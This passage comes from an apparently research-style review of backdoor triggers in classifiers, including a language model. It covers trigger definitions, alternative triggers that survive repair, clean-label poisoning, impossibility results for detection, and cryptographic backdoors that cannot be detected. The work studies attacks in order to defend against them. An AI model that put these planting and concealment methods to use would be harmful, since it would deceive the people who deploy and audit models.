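(ii) P(f(F(x)) = y) ≥ 1 − ε₂,

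where ε₁ and ε₂ are small positive constants. In other words, F changes an image only slightly, and the network nearly always gives the result the target label. The attack success rate estimates the probability in (ii). Since F can be any function, the definition covers stickers, filters, warps and generated patches alike, as long as d rates the change as small.

### Choosing the distance

A blended overlay with α = 0.1 changes each colour value x by F(x) − x = 0.1(t − x), where t is the overlay value at that point. For example, a value of 0.2 under an overlay value of 0.9 becomes 0.27. If colour values are scaled to run from 0 to 1, t and x differ by at most 1, so no value changes by more than 0.1. If d is the largest change to any single value, the overlay therefore meets condition (i) with ε₁ = 0.1.

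A patch counts as a large change under the same distance. A white sticker over a black pixel changes its values by 1, the maximum, so the sticker counts as no smaller a change than replacing the whole picture. If d counts changed pixels instead, the sticker is small, because a 3-by-3 sticker on a 32-by-32 image covers 9 of 1,024 pixels. But the overlay is then very large, because it changes nearly all of them.

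A limit on Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) can admit both the sticker and the overlay, but a limit loose enough for some other patches also leaves ample room for adversarial noise. The sticker changes 27 values by at most 1 each, which gives a distance of at most 5.2, and the overlay changes 3,072 values by at most 0.1 each, which gives at most about 5.5. A limit of 6 would admit both. *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* reports the average Euclidean size of four patch triggers on 224-by-224 images, ranging from 1.04 for a single pixel to 47.51 for a polygon. A limit loose enough for the polygon would also let every value in the image change by 0.12, or 31 levels out of 255.

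Abad and colleagues concede that, for warps, it is not always possible to name a distance under which the change is small. One could measure how far the contents of the picture move, but only someone who already suspected a warp would choose that measure. A defender also has to fix the distance d before the search starts. If d could be chosen after seeing the trigger, condition (i) would exclude nothing, because dividing any distance by a million gives another valid distance.

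Abad and colleagues trained four kinds of backdoor, two of which fit the paper's own definition poorly. On CIFAR-10, images with their generated patches had an SSIM score of only 0.014, so they shared almost no structure with the originals. Their warp worked on just 60.29% of images for a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, which makes ε₂ about 0.4.

### One backdoor, many triggers

Abad and colleagues mainly claim that many changes besides the attacker's trigger can activate a backdoor. As FeatureRE does, they split the network into a first part A and a second part B, but they split it just before the final layer, where ResNet18 has 512 activations. They argue that poisoning creates a region R in the space of possible activations. The injected trigger moves an image's activations into R, and other changes, which they call alternative triggers, can do the same.

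They compare this to a hash function, which turns inputs of any length into a short code. Many inputs share each code, but good hash functions, unlike neural networks, are designed so that nobody can find two that do.

They locate R by computing a backdoor direction v from the average difference between triggered and clean activations, much as Karayalçin and colleagues did, and scaling it to length 1. In the four-neuron example used for FeatureRE, the "aeroplane" score was neuron 4 plus twice neuron 3, and the trigger drove neuron 3 to about 9. In that example, v is roughly (−0.06, −0.12, 0.99, 0). Each step of length 1 along v adds about 2 to the "aeroplane" score and barely affects the other scores. The trigger moves the images about 8.6 steps along v on average, but the clean cat is classified as an "aeroplane" after 3.4 steps and the clean truck after 1.4. Other changes that raise neuron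 3 by much less than the trigger does would therefore also work.

The argument that alternative triggers exist has four steps:

1. The trigger moves most images' activations in roughly the same direction, v.
2. Moving along v raises the target label's score far more than any other score.
3. Any change to an image that moves its activations far enough along v therefore produces the target label.
4. The network compresses images into far fewer numbers, so many different changes can cause that movement.

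Abad and colleagues tested the second step on a network with a patch backdoor. They moved the activations of 100 CIFAR-10 images along v. At 60% of the distance to the triggered activations, the average probability of the target label had risen from about 7% to about 90%.

Their abstract calls the argument a proof, which is too strong because they offer the first step only as a reasonable expectation, and the fourth step has a gap. It shows that many images share the same activations, but condition (i) requires one of those images to lie close to a given photograph, and compression does not guarantee that. The argument also does not depend on poisoning, since a clean network also has a direction that leads from the average picture to the average aeroplane, and moving along it raises the "aeroplane" score too.

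They also assume that a triggered image keeps the target label under most slight disturbances, because a trigger that failed after JPEG compression would be of little use to an attacker. This already implies that alternative triggers exist in a weak sense, since a sticker in a slightly different shade would also work. The interesting alternatives look nothing like the injected trigger.

Older experiments had already found such cases for patches. Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, planted 51 different black-and-white 3-by-3 patterns in CIFAR-10 networks and searched each network for the whole range of 3-by-3 patches that activated the backdoor. A network trained on a checkerboard also responded to the checkerboard's negative and to patterns in between. The patches found for the true target label worked on more than 94.3% of images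 on average, while those found for the other nine labels worked on less than 5.8%, a gap that a general weakness of the networks would not produce.

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, had people construct new patches by hand after looking at a network's adversarial images. On one five-class network, the best patch looked different from the injected trigger and worked on more images (89.20% against 72.60%). In a small user study, participants' patches worked 97% of the time on poisoned networks and 6% of the time on clean ones.

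### What survives a repair

Abad and colleagues extended the question to overlays, warps and generated patches, and asked whether alternative triggers still work after a network is repaired. They repaired CIFAR-10 networks with BAN's repair mode, which retrains a network while disturbing its neurons, and with NAD (Neural Attention Distillation), which retrains it to match a clean network's internal responses. They then searched each repaired network for alternative triggers, using full access to the network to compute a separate change for each image.

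| Backdoor | Injected trigger after BAN | Alternatives after BAN | Injected trigger after NAD | Alternatives after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| Blended overlay | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Generated patch | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

By Abad and colleagues' measure, a ten-class network that ignores the trigger scores about 10%, so both repairs disabled nearly all the injected triggers. The alternative triggers still worked on most images, so Abad and colleagues conclude that the repairs removed the trigger but left the backdoor in place.

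### Alternative triggers or adversarial examples

That conclusion holds only if the alternatives use the backdoor. Conditions (i) and (ii) do not involve training or an attacker, and F can be any function, including a program that computes new adversarial noise for each image. Ordinary adversarial attacks therefore meet the definition of a trigger, on clean networks as well as poisoned ones.

The region R was meant to make the distinction, but Abad and colleagues first define it as some part of the set of activations that B labels as the target, and later as the whole set. Under the later definition, every genuine photograph of an aeroplane lies in the backdoor region, and a defence that erased the region would stop the network recognising aeroplanes. Suppose that a change to the clean cat in the four-neuron network raises neuron 4 from 1 to 9 and leaves neuron 3, which carries the backdoor,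 at 0. The network then classifies the image as "aeroplane" by 9 to 8, so the activations are in R even though the backdoor neuron is unchanged.

Abad and colleagues write that a high success rate alone does not show that a change exploits the backdoor, so they steer their search along v to make sure that it does. In their results, however, the steering made no visible difference to success. On ResNet18, an ordinary targeted attack, which only seeks the target label, matched or slightly beat the steered attack in all twelve combinations of dataset and backdoor, with the same limit on the change. For the patch backdoor on CIFAR-10, the ordinary attack succeeded 99.89% of the time and the steered attack 99.78%.

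They also found that the ordinary attack moved activations along v almost as far as the steered attack did, and took this as a sign that the backdoor region is large. Another explanation is that v mostly points towards the target class, so anything the network labels "aeroplane" lies some way along it. Measuring how far genuine aeroplane photographs lie along v would help decide between these explanations, but they don't report this.

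The size of the permitted change makes the problem worse. In the main experiments, each colour value could move by up to 32 levels out of 255, more than the overlay with α = 0.1 can move it. With that much freedom, an attack on a clean network might succeed nearly as often as on a backdoored one. The tests on repaired networks use the default limit of 8 levels given in the appendix, which is stricter but still common in ordinary adversarial attacks. Abad and colleagues tested clean networks only with the injected triggers, which produced the target label no more often than chance. Neither the main text nor the appendices report a search for alternative triggers on a clean network.

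Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, also tried to revive backdoors after repair, and they included that control by testing clean networks too. They added one shared disturbance of at most 13 levels to images that already carried a trigger. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18, this produced the target label 93.92% of the time in repaired networks and 85.00% in clean ones. The averages over four combinations of network and dataset were 79.31% and 61.72%. Repaired networks therefore seem more vulnerable than clean ones, but a large part of the attack's success does not depend on the backdoor.

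*Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) reports a similar comparison for targeted noise of at most 8 levels. The noise succeeded 41% to 76% of the time on clean classifiers, depending on which network generated it, and 82% to 97% of the time on backdoored ones. The gap is wider here, but the attacker had poisoned the backdoored classifiers with the same kind of noise.

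Compared with these figures, 74% to 87% after BAN is not clearly more than a clean network would give, though the tests differ too much for direct subtraction. Some evidence also suggests that planting a backdoor matters. With a limit of 8 levels, Abad and colleagues' ordinary targeted attack succeeded 97% to 99% of the time on CIFAR-10 networks with a patch, overlay or warp backdoor, but only 22% of the time on the one with generated patches. Something about how they trained these networks changed their vulnerability, but without a clean network for comparison, we cannot tell whether three backdoors raised it or the fourth lowered it.

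Researchers also disagree about which label untargeted attacks, where any wrong label counts as success, tend to reach. *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that in a backdoored network such attacks tend to end at the target label, and that the resulting images activate the same neurons as triggered ones. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports the same tendency whichever label the attacker chose, and Karayalçin and colleagues note that existing defences rely on it. Abad and colleagues instead found that the target was among the labels reached least often, with only 1.03% of images reaching it in the warp network. Their explanation is that the attack crosses the nearest class boundary, and most images are not near the backdoor region.

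It is not clear why the results differ. Part of the reason may be that the networks of Abad and colleagues were rather weak. Their ResNet18 had about 79% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 94% for WaNet's network. But if the backdoor region is far from most images, a small change that produces the target label may well do so without moving the image into that region.

### Reuse as a dividing line

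Checking whether the same change works on other images is a better way to separate triggers from adversarial examples. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) makes this distinction, noting that an attacker can put one trigger on any input and can plant the same trigger in any model. *TOP* (2021) turned this into a detection test that computes an adversarial change for one image and adds it to others. The change readily carries over in poisoned networks but is more likely to fail in clean ones.

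Abad and colleagues computed each of their alternative triggers for a single image, so these triggers have not passed this test. They leave universal alternatives to future work and say that these would be the strongest evidence for a stable backdoor region. The patches of Qiao and colleagues and of Sun, Agarwal and Kolter passed the test, so their evidence for alternative triggers is more convincing, although it covers only patches.

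A strict rule that a trigger must be reusable across images would exclude a known kind of trigger, the generated patch, which is made for one image and by design does nothing on another. Reuse is also weak evidence of a trigger unless the change is fairly small, since the 85.00% that Zhu and colleagues measured on clean networks came from a shared disturbance. A later section discusses another proposal, that a trigger depends on a secret only the attacker knows.

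### Whether the inverted trigger must match

If many triggers activate the same backdoor, a defender may not need to find the attacker's trigger. Abad and colleagues hold that any change that activates the backdoor region is enough for detection, but that removing one trigger does not repair the network.

The claim about detection has the same difficulty, because a defender without the injected trigger cannot compute v. The defender knows only that a small change produces a certain label, which also happens on clean networks. In *Isolate Trigger*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran their inversion method on clean networks for digits, traffic signs and faces, and the inverted triggers worked 81.42%, 73.66% and 90.48% of the time. They call these weaknesses natural backdoors and recommend repairing them, which is sensible, but a defender who wants to know whether a supplier tampered with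 the network needs further evidence.

SmoothInv, the method in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, treats a change that also works on other images as a sign of a backdoor. It averages the network's predictions over 40 noisy copies of one clean image, which suppresses features too fragile to survive the noise. It then changes the image until the averaged prediction is the label guessed to be the backdoor's target. In each of the four backdoored networks tested, the change computed for the true target label also worked on other images, while changes computed for normal labels barely did.

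The results also show why that paper separates "successful" inversion from "faithful" inversion.

| Injected trigger | Success of injected trigger | Success of inverted trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Polygon | 100.00% | 88.00% |
| Square of random colours | 54.00% | 88.20% |
| Nine-pixel pattern | 99.29% | 99.50% |
| Single pixel | 79.73% | 99.53% |

For the coloured square, the inverted trigger was far more successful than the injected one but only loosely faithful to it, consisting of isolated red, green and blue spots whose positions varied from image to image. For the polygon, the inverted trigger had the right green colour and sat on the object in the foreground, as the injected one did, and the paper counts it as faithful. But the search could change an image by a Euclidean distance of at most 10, while the injected polygon changes it by 47.51 on average, so the two resulting images must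 be at least 37.5 apart on average. Faithfulness, like smallness, depends on the distance measure chosen, and here it was judged by eye.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues argue that it is worth the effort to recover a trigger that closely matches the injected one. They compared inverted and injected triggers pixel by pixel in six backdoored networks, and examined how the match related to detection accuracy and to the injected trigger's success after repair.

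| Network and backdoor | Average pixel difference | Detection accuracy | Injected trigger after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, two patches | 0.0026 | 0.99 | 0.04% |
| Digits, patch | 0.0052 | 0.99 | 0.10% |
| Traffic signs, patch | 0.0224 | 0.98 | 0.13% |
| Faces, coloured square | 0.0708 | 0.99 | 0.22% |
| Digits, sinusoid | 0.2290 | 0.96 | 2.17% |
| Traffic signs, sinusoid | 0.2897 | 0.97 | 2.60% |

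The closer the match, the less of the attack remained after repair, without exception. But each row is a different attack, and most of the difference lies between the four local triggers and the two sinusoids, which cover the whole picture. Full-image triggers may be harder both to reconstruct and to remove, in which case the closer match did not cause the better repair. The differences are also small, since every repair brought the attack's success rate below 3%. Sun, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that, once the defender knows the target class, retraining with random images in place of the trigger can bring the success rate below 30%.

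A fairer test keeps the network fixed and varies only the inverted trigger. Qiao and colleagues did this with their 51 patterns, running an ordinary inversion ten times on each network and retraining with the one trigger from each run. Afterwards, the injected trigger's success rate ranged from 2.4% to 51.4%, compared with an average of 2.4% after retraining with the injected trigger itself. In the cases they plotted, the inverted trigger barely resembled the injected one, and they attribute some of the failed repairs to this mismatch.

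The defender can get close to that result without identifying the injected trigger. When Qiao and colleagues retrained with samples from the whole range of working patches, the success rate fell to between 1.2% and 5.9%, because the range covered the attacker's pattern. However, their method assumes that the defender knows the patch's size, and nobody has an equally compact set of candidates for warps or filters.

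Abad and colleagues retrained backdoored networks on images with the exact injected trigger and correct labels. This disabled the trigger in most networks, though not the generated patches, and alternative triggers often still worked. Even after they retrained with these alternatives, the same alternatives still worked more than 95% of the time for patch, overlay and warp backdoors on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18. They attribute this to a broad backdoor region that remains after any one trigger is disabled. Ordinary adversarial noise could produce the same result, because a few rounds of retraining on noise made for some images may not protect a network against noise made for others. If that is the cause, blocking every alternative would require making the network resistant to adversarial examples in general, which is much harder than removing a backdoor.

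## The trigger as a feature of the training data

Some backdoors work on unmodified inputs, although the definitions so far all describe a trigger as a change that somebody makes to an input. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) define a backdoor as a second task that the attacker trains the network to perform alongside its main one. The network gives the attacker's answer on inputs with a certain feature, the trigger, and the ordinary answer on all others. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call a trigger semantic if it can occur naturally, as a rare car colour does.

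The trigger is thus a yes-or-no property of the input, as in the *BadNets* definition, but the second task can be more than outputting a fixed target label. One of their networks read two-digit numbers, and a pixel pattern in the corner made it add the digits instead, so that 73 became 10. A different pattern made it multiply them, giving 21. Both backdoors worked about 95% of the time. An inversion method that searches for a pattern sending every image to one target label would not be suited to these backdoors, because their output depends on the digits in the image.

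For a semantic trigger, they fine-tuned a language model to judge whether film reviews were positive, and to answer "positive" whenever a review mentioned Ed Wood, a director notorious for bad films. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell only from 91.4% to 91.3%. The network gave the attacker's answer on 98% of reviews with the name, against 53% for a clean network. Few of the test reviews mention Ed Wood, so most of the 98% presumably comes from reviews into which the researchers inserted the name. But they also show unedited, scathing reviews that the network called positive. The attacker doesn't have to edit these reviews, because anyone who mentions Ed Wood sets off the backdoor.

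The feature has to be rare because the two tasks require different outputs on inputs that have it, so a common feature would lower the accuracy that the customer checks. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also point out that Neural Cleanse and similar methods cannot, by construction, find semantic triggers, since they search for a small pattern that works wherever it is pasted. A defender could instead search for edits that add a feature, such as repainting every car, but would need to know which features to try, and many different edits add the same feature.

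### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that nothing distinguishes a trigger from the other features in the data unless one makes assumptions about the data or the attack. They consider a defender who has the training set and wants to find the doctored examples in it. Many defences treat these examples as outliers and borrow from robust statistics, which studies how to learn from partly corrupted data. The guarantees in that field depend on knowing what clean data look like, for example that they roughly follow a bell curve, and nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

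In their first example of an attack, they pasted computer-generated hats onto cats in the ImageNet training set and left the labels unchanged. The trained network then leaned towards "cat" whenever they added a hat to a picture of something else. Each altered training picture shows a cat in a hat and has the correct label, so it is unclear why a detector should flag it.

The other two examples need no attacker during training. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet network classify it as "tennis ball", and adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images of other classes makes networks more likely to classify them as "deer". Khaddaj and colleagues credit the antler example to *ABS*, a paper by Liu, Lee and colleagues on scanning networks for backdoors.

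The tennis ball is the weaker example because ImageNet has a "tennis ball" class, so a network that gives this answer for a picture with a tennis ball in it is not clearly wrong. A horse with antlers is still plainly a horse, so any other answer is an error. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) include this distinction in a definition that covers both planted and natural backdoors. The network must be accurate on clean inputs, the trigger must cause misclassification, the same transformation must work on most of the victim's inputs, and a person must still see the original class in the transformed input.

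Tao and colleagues found 315 natural backdoors in 56 normally trained models, while existing scanners found at most 65. In one ImageNet network, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture caused 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to be classified as one class. In a film-review classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the predicted label of 90% of the test reviews. Tao and colleagues trace these weaknesses mainly to the composition of the datasets, which fits the view that triggers are features. The US TrojAI programme, covered in a later section, has also measured natural Trojans. *EX-RAY* (2021) tried to distinguish injected backdoors from natural features, using an idea close to K-Arm's symmetry check. Tao and colleagues see less reason to distinguish them, because an attacker can exploit both.

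### How much of this is proved

Khaddaj and colleagues do not prove that triggers are indistinguishable from features. They support the claim with examples, and their proofs concern the detection method described below. But the hat example leads to a short logical argument. Suppose two training sets are identical, but an attacker added the cats in hats to one, while the photographers for the other had dressed up their own cats. A detector that sees only the data must give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them. A defender who has only the trained network has the same problem, because identical data and training provide no evidence of who supplied the pictures.

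This argument covers only attacks whose training data could also have arisen without an attacker. Stop signs with yellow squares and the label "speed limit" hardly meet that condition. Even the hat pictures don't quite meet it, since Khaddaj and colleagues call them "at least somewhat realistic" and suggest that better editing would help. So no detector can catch every conceivable attack without assumptions, but how many practical attacks would escape detection remains an open question.

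*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves an impossibility result for detectors that have the training set and the exact probability distribution of clean data. The detector must decide whether some of the training examples came from a second distribution, which is required to be very different from the clean one. If there are infinitely many possible examples, then for every detector there is some attack against which it does no better than a coin toss. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, guaranteeing an error rate of 10% would need at least 10^3697 training examples.

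An example with smaller numbers shows the idea of the proof. Suppose there are a billion equally likely images, and the attacker picks a million of them at random and takes all planted examples from that million. The two distributions are very different, because an honestly sampled image would be in the attacker's million only 0.1% of the time. But the detector has no information about which million the attacker picked. In a training set of 100 images, all from the attacker, the chance that any image appears twice is about 0.5%. Without a repeat, the detector can't distinguish the set from an honest sample.

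These planted examples, however, are clean images with their proper labels, so a network trained on them learns no backdoor for a defender to miss. The theorem shows that a difference between distributions can be impossible to detect, but not that a working attack can go undetected. Pichler and colleagues come closer in a toy example where the detector examines the data along a single direction. An attacker who knows that direction flips the labels of some points and moves them so that the data look the same along it, while the classifier's boundary shifts. In their illustration, though, the attacker replaced half of the 150 points on average.

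*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) constructs backdoors that work and stay hidden, but that is a different result, which relies on cryptography and a secret key.

### What earlier defences assume

Khaddaj and colleagues identify four assumptions that backdoor defences have relied on, each of which can fail in a different way.

Some defences, such as FeatureRE and BTI-DBF, assume that doctored and clean examples are separable in the network's internal features. An attacker who knows about such a defence can train the network to defeat it. Other defences assume that the trigger has a simple structure, such as the small size that Neural Cleanse looks for. A trigger such as a hat, however, can be large and complicated without looking suspicious.

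A third group assumes that doctored examples don't help the network classify clean ones. That is reasonable when the labels are wrong, but the correctly labelled pictures in a clean-label attack can help the network classify clean pictures as well as learn the trigger.

The last assumption is that every feature the network needs appears in more clean images than the attacker can alter. Under this assumption, one can train many networks on separate portions of the data and have them vote, which certifies that a few altered images cannot change the outcome. But many useful features occur in only a handful of images, and a network trained on a small portion of the data may never see them. In practice, certifying against more than a few altered images reduces accuracy.

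### The strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature is any function φ that returns 1 or 0 for an image, and its support is the set of training images for which it returns 1. They define strength using many networks, each trained on a random part of the training set.

The output function g(k) is the average margin on images with the feature, taken over networks that saw exactly k such images in training, not counting the image under test. The margin is the score of the image's given label minus the highest score of any other label, so it is positive when the network agrees with the label. For a doctored image, the given label is usually the attacker's. The strength is the gain from one more example:

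s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

Suppose an attacker puts a red square on four pictures of various things and labels them all "dog". Four other pictures contain snow and are labelled correctly. The figures below are invented.

| Images with the feature seen in training, k | Red square, g(k) | Red square, s(k) | Snow, g(k) | Snow, s(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 5 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | −1 | 5 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
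| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 6 | – | 2.7 | – |

A network trained without red squares classifies a picture of a horse marked with one as a horse, so the margin for "dog" is −6. Training on two marked pictures is enough to change the prediction to "dog". Training on some snowy pictures does little to help the network classify others, because it can already classify them by what else they show.

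The formal assumption compares features at k = αp, where p is the number of images that contain the trigger and α is the fraction of the data each network trains on. At this k, the trigger must be stronger, by at least some margin δ, than every other feature that appears in p images. Here p = 4. If each network trains on half the data, then k = 2 and the strengths being compared are 2 and 0.1.

Khaddaj and colleagues defend the assumption by linking it to the attack's success. The trigger should do nothing without doctored images and work with all p of them, so g must rise a long way between 0 and p, and the strength must be large somewhere in that range, though not necessarily at αp. If the attacker had doctored many more images and g had levelled off at 7 before αp, an extra one would add nothing, so the strength at αp would be zero even though the trigger always worked.

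They also argue that if some natural feature were stronger than the planted trigger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to prefer the planted one. This does not follow from the definition, which measures a natural feature's strength only on images that already have it. Their own example of a strong feature is a rare breed of dog, where a few more photographs quickly improve accuracy on that breed. But the obvious way to add the breed to a picture of a truck is to paste in the dog, which makes "dog" a reasonable label for the picture.

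### An experiment with 100,000 networks

To see whether real triggers behave like the red square in the table, they put a small red square on a random 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images (1%) and relabeled those images as class 0. They trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data. For each image and each k, they averaged the margin over the networks trained on exactly k marked images but not on that image.

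The margin on marked images rose steadily with k, while the margin on clean images stayed flat, so the strength of the trigger was positive throughout the observable range. That range is narrow because a random half of the data nearly always contains between about 220 and 280 of the 500 marked images. The plot therefore shows the slope near k = 250 but not how the backdoor first forms.

### Finding the doctored images

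A defender does not know which feature to measure, and there are too many to try one by one. Khaddaj and colleagues avoid this search by using datamodels, which predict a network's margin on an image by adding up one weight for each training image the network saw. If image A has a large positive weight for image B, training on A helps the network give B its label. The weights form a table with a row and a column for every training image.

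We can then use the table to estimate the strength of any feature. For each image with the feature, we subtract the average weight of the training images without it from the average weight of those that share it. For example, if marked images add 0.03 to one another's margins on average and unmarked ones add 0.001, the estimated strength is 0.029. The doctored images should therefore form a group whose members raise one another's margins by an unusually large amount, and the task is to find that group.

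Their guarantee says that if the datamodels are accurate and the trigger is the strongest feature by a wide enough margin, the best-scoring group of size p consists of exactly the doctored images. The required margin is

δ > 2pC√ε · n^(1/4),

where n is the number of training images, ε bounds the average squared error of the datamodels, and C is a constant.

This condition is demanding because a feature can be any function. One rival to "has a red square" is the same feature with one marked image swapped for a clean one. If p = 500 and the marked images all help one another equally, the rival is only about 0.4% weaker, so δ can be no larger than that. But the required margin grows with both p and n. Khaddaj and colleagues mention restricting features to a class of "valid" ones, but the group search allows every set of p images. They test the two assumptions separately and do not check this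 inequality.

Finding the best group exactly is also too slow, and the defender does not know p. They therefore use an approximation:

1. Choose a group size from ten options between 10 and 5,120 and start with a random group.
2. Swap one image in and one out, always choosing the swap that improves the score most, until no swap helps.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times for each size.
4. Rank the training images by how often they end up in a final group, giving less weight to large groups.
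5. Delete the top 10% and train a new network on the rest.

The table gives the success rate of eight attacks on CIFAR-10 before and after this treatment, and under two older defences. Spectral Signatures looks for outliers in the internal features, and Inverse Self-Paced Learning (ISPL) assumes that training on doctored examples does not improve performance on clean ones. The first four attacks use wrong labels, and the other four are clean-label attacks, some with adversarial noise to make the trigger easier to learn.

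| Attack | Images doctored | No defence | Spectral Signatures | ISPL | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wrong labels | 1.5% | 87.94% | 73.78% | 0.70% | 0.81% |
| 2. Wrong labels | 5% | 96.38% | 95.40% | 0.67% | 1.44% |
| 3. Wrong labels | 1.5% | 50.49% | 10.44% | 0.58% | 1.18% |
| 4. Wrong labels | 5% | 99.21% | 95.85% | 0.75% | 2.30% |
| 5. Clean labels, noise | 1.5% | 15.66% | 0.80% | 0.71% | 0.92% |
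| 6. Clean labels, noise | 5% | 58.57% | 0.67% | 0.66% | 0.77% |
| 7. Clean labels | 5% | 26.09% | 9.17% | 9.90% | 3.56% |
| 8. Clean labels | 10% | 50.62% | 24.72% | 26.07% | 3.42% |

The new method brought every attack below 4% and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. ISPL did slightly better on the first six attacks. The new method was clearly ahead only on the last two, where clean-label images seem to violate ISPL's assumption.

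The second attack shows how the assumption can break. Here 2,500 images carried the trigger, so each half of the data held about 1,250 of them. A few more or fewer made no difference to the network, so the trigger's strength was essentially zero. The estimated strengths ranked a doctored image above a clean one only 60.9% of the time, where chance would give 50%. When the researchers trained on 30% of the data instead of half, this rose to 99.34%. For the result in the table, they used the smaller portions and deleted 20% of the images instead of 10%. But they found the fault by looking at the strength of a trigger they had planted themselves, while a defender would see only an unhelpful ranking.

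In the other seven settings the same figure was at least 97%, which Khaddaj and colleagues take as a sign that the trigger was the strongest feature. This is indirect evidence at best, because the calculation starts from the true list of doctored images and checks whether they help one another more than they help clean images. It does not compare the trigger with any natural feature. The full search starts without that list, so its success is better evidence.

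### What a defender would need

The method needs the training data and a lot of computation. Each experiment took about a day on 16 GPUs, even with small images and a network that trains in 40 seconds. Someone inverting a finished network has no training set to take subsets of, so they cannot compute g(k).

The definition can miss a backdoor even when the training data is available. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's main attack, malicious training code creates triggered inputs while the network trains, and the stored images are all clean. A pixel-pattern trigger then appears in none of them, so its support is empty and its strength is undefined, although the network responds to it 99% of the time.

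A natural feature could also be the strongest one, in which case the method would delete the images most important for training, such as those of the rare breed. The method as tested deletes a fixed share of the images whether or not anyone has tampered with them, so it can't be used to tell whether a dataset has been poisoned. All eight test sets contained an attack. Pichler and colleagues criticise this practice in the literature, noting that almost no defences are tested on clean models, so their false alarm rates are unknown.

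Later research supports the more modest claim that a backdoor can be traced to the training examples that caused it. Datamodels are one form of data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to an output. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) tested this by adding small black-and-white grids to 1% of CIFAR-10, with a different grid for each class. Its best method retrieved the responsible images almost perfectly. *Daunce* (2025) applies attribution to three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini. When a query triggered the backdoor, the training examples ranked as most influential consistently included planted ones.

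*Which Influence Are We Estimating* (2026) cut a language-model backdoor's success rate from 80.9% to about 5% by deleting the 10% of training examples that attribution ranked highest. The result depended heavily on the quantity tracked. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the same attribution method scored 0.872 when tracking the model's score for the answer and 0.481 when tracking the loss on the whole response.

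The CIFAR-10 and *Daunce* tests start from an input that already sets off the backdoor, which a defender usually doesn't have. Khaddaj and colleagues tried to find the planted examples without such an input, which is harder and required the assumption about strength.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) note that Khaddaj and colleagues consider only data poisoning, whereas they let the attacker change the model in any way. They too find that defence is impossible without some assumption, because an attacker free to choose the trigger could make the original and backdoored models interchangeable. They assume that the attack must work for a randomly chosen trigger, and make no assumption about the data or the trigger's strength.

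## The trigger as a secret key or a random input

Anyone who has seen the yellow square can set off the road-sign backdoor by sticking another one on a sign. *BadNets* describes a trigger as a secret property, but the definitions so far don't depend on its secrecy. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues make the secret part of the definition and use cryptography to work out how much an attacker can use it to hide.

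### A backdoor as two algorithms

Their main definition covers classifiers with two labels, −1 and 1. A backdoor is a pair of algorithms:

- **Backdoor** trains a classifier h and also outputs a secret key, bk.
- **Activate** takes an input x and the key, and outputs a new input x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h(x′) = −h(x).

Whoever holds the key can therefore flip the answer by changing the input by at most γ. The trigger function is F(x) = Activate(x; bk). Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm could secretly sell applicants a service that tells them how to change the last few digits of the requested amount so that the bank approves the loan.

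A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish the models that Backdoor produces from those of Train, the honest training algorithm the customer asked for. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, a security parameter comparable to the length of a key. The program's advantage over guessing must shrink faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in n. The program can only submit inputs and observe the outputs in black-box undetectability, while it has all the weights in white-box undetectability.

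A backdoor is non-replicable if an observer who can choose many inputs and obtain the triggered version of each gets essentially no help in flipping the answer on further inputs. Most triggers described so far are replicable. For example, one photograph of a sticker is enough to copy it.

The definition makes a comparison because a network may have ordinary adversarial examples, which an observer can find without help. Like the definition of Abad and colleagues, this one therefore admits adversarial examples, although Goldwasser and colleagues do not say so explicitly. If Backdoor is the same algorithm as Train, the key is the network itself, and Activate computes adversarial noise, then Backdoor and Activate together count as an undetectable, non-replicable backdoor wherever the noise works. The constructions in the paper are more interesting because their triggers require a secret.

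### A trigger that nobody can forge

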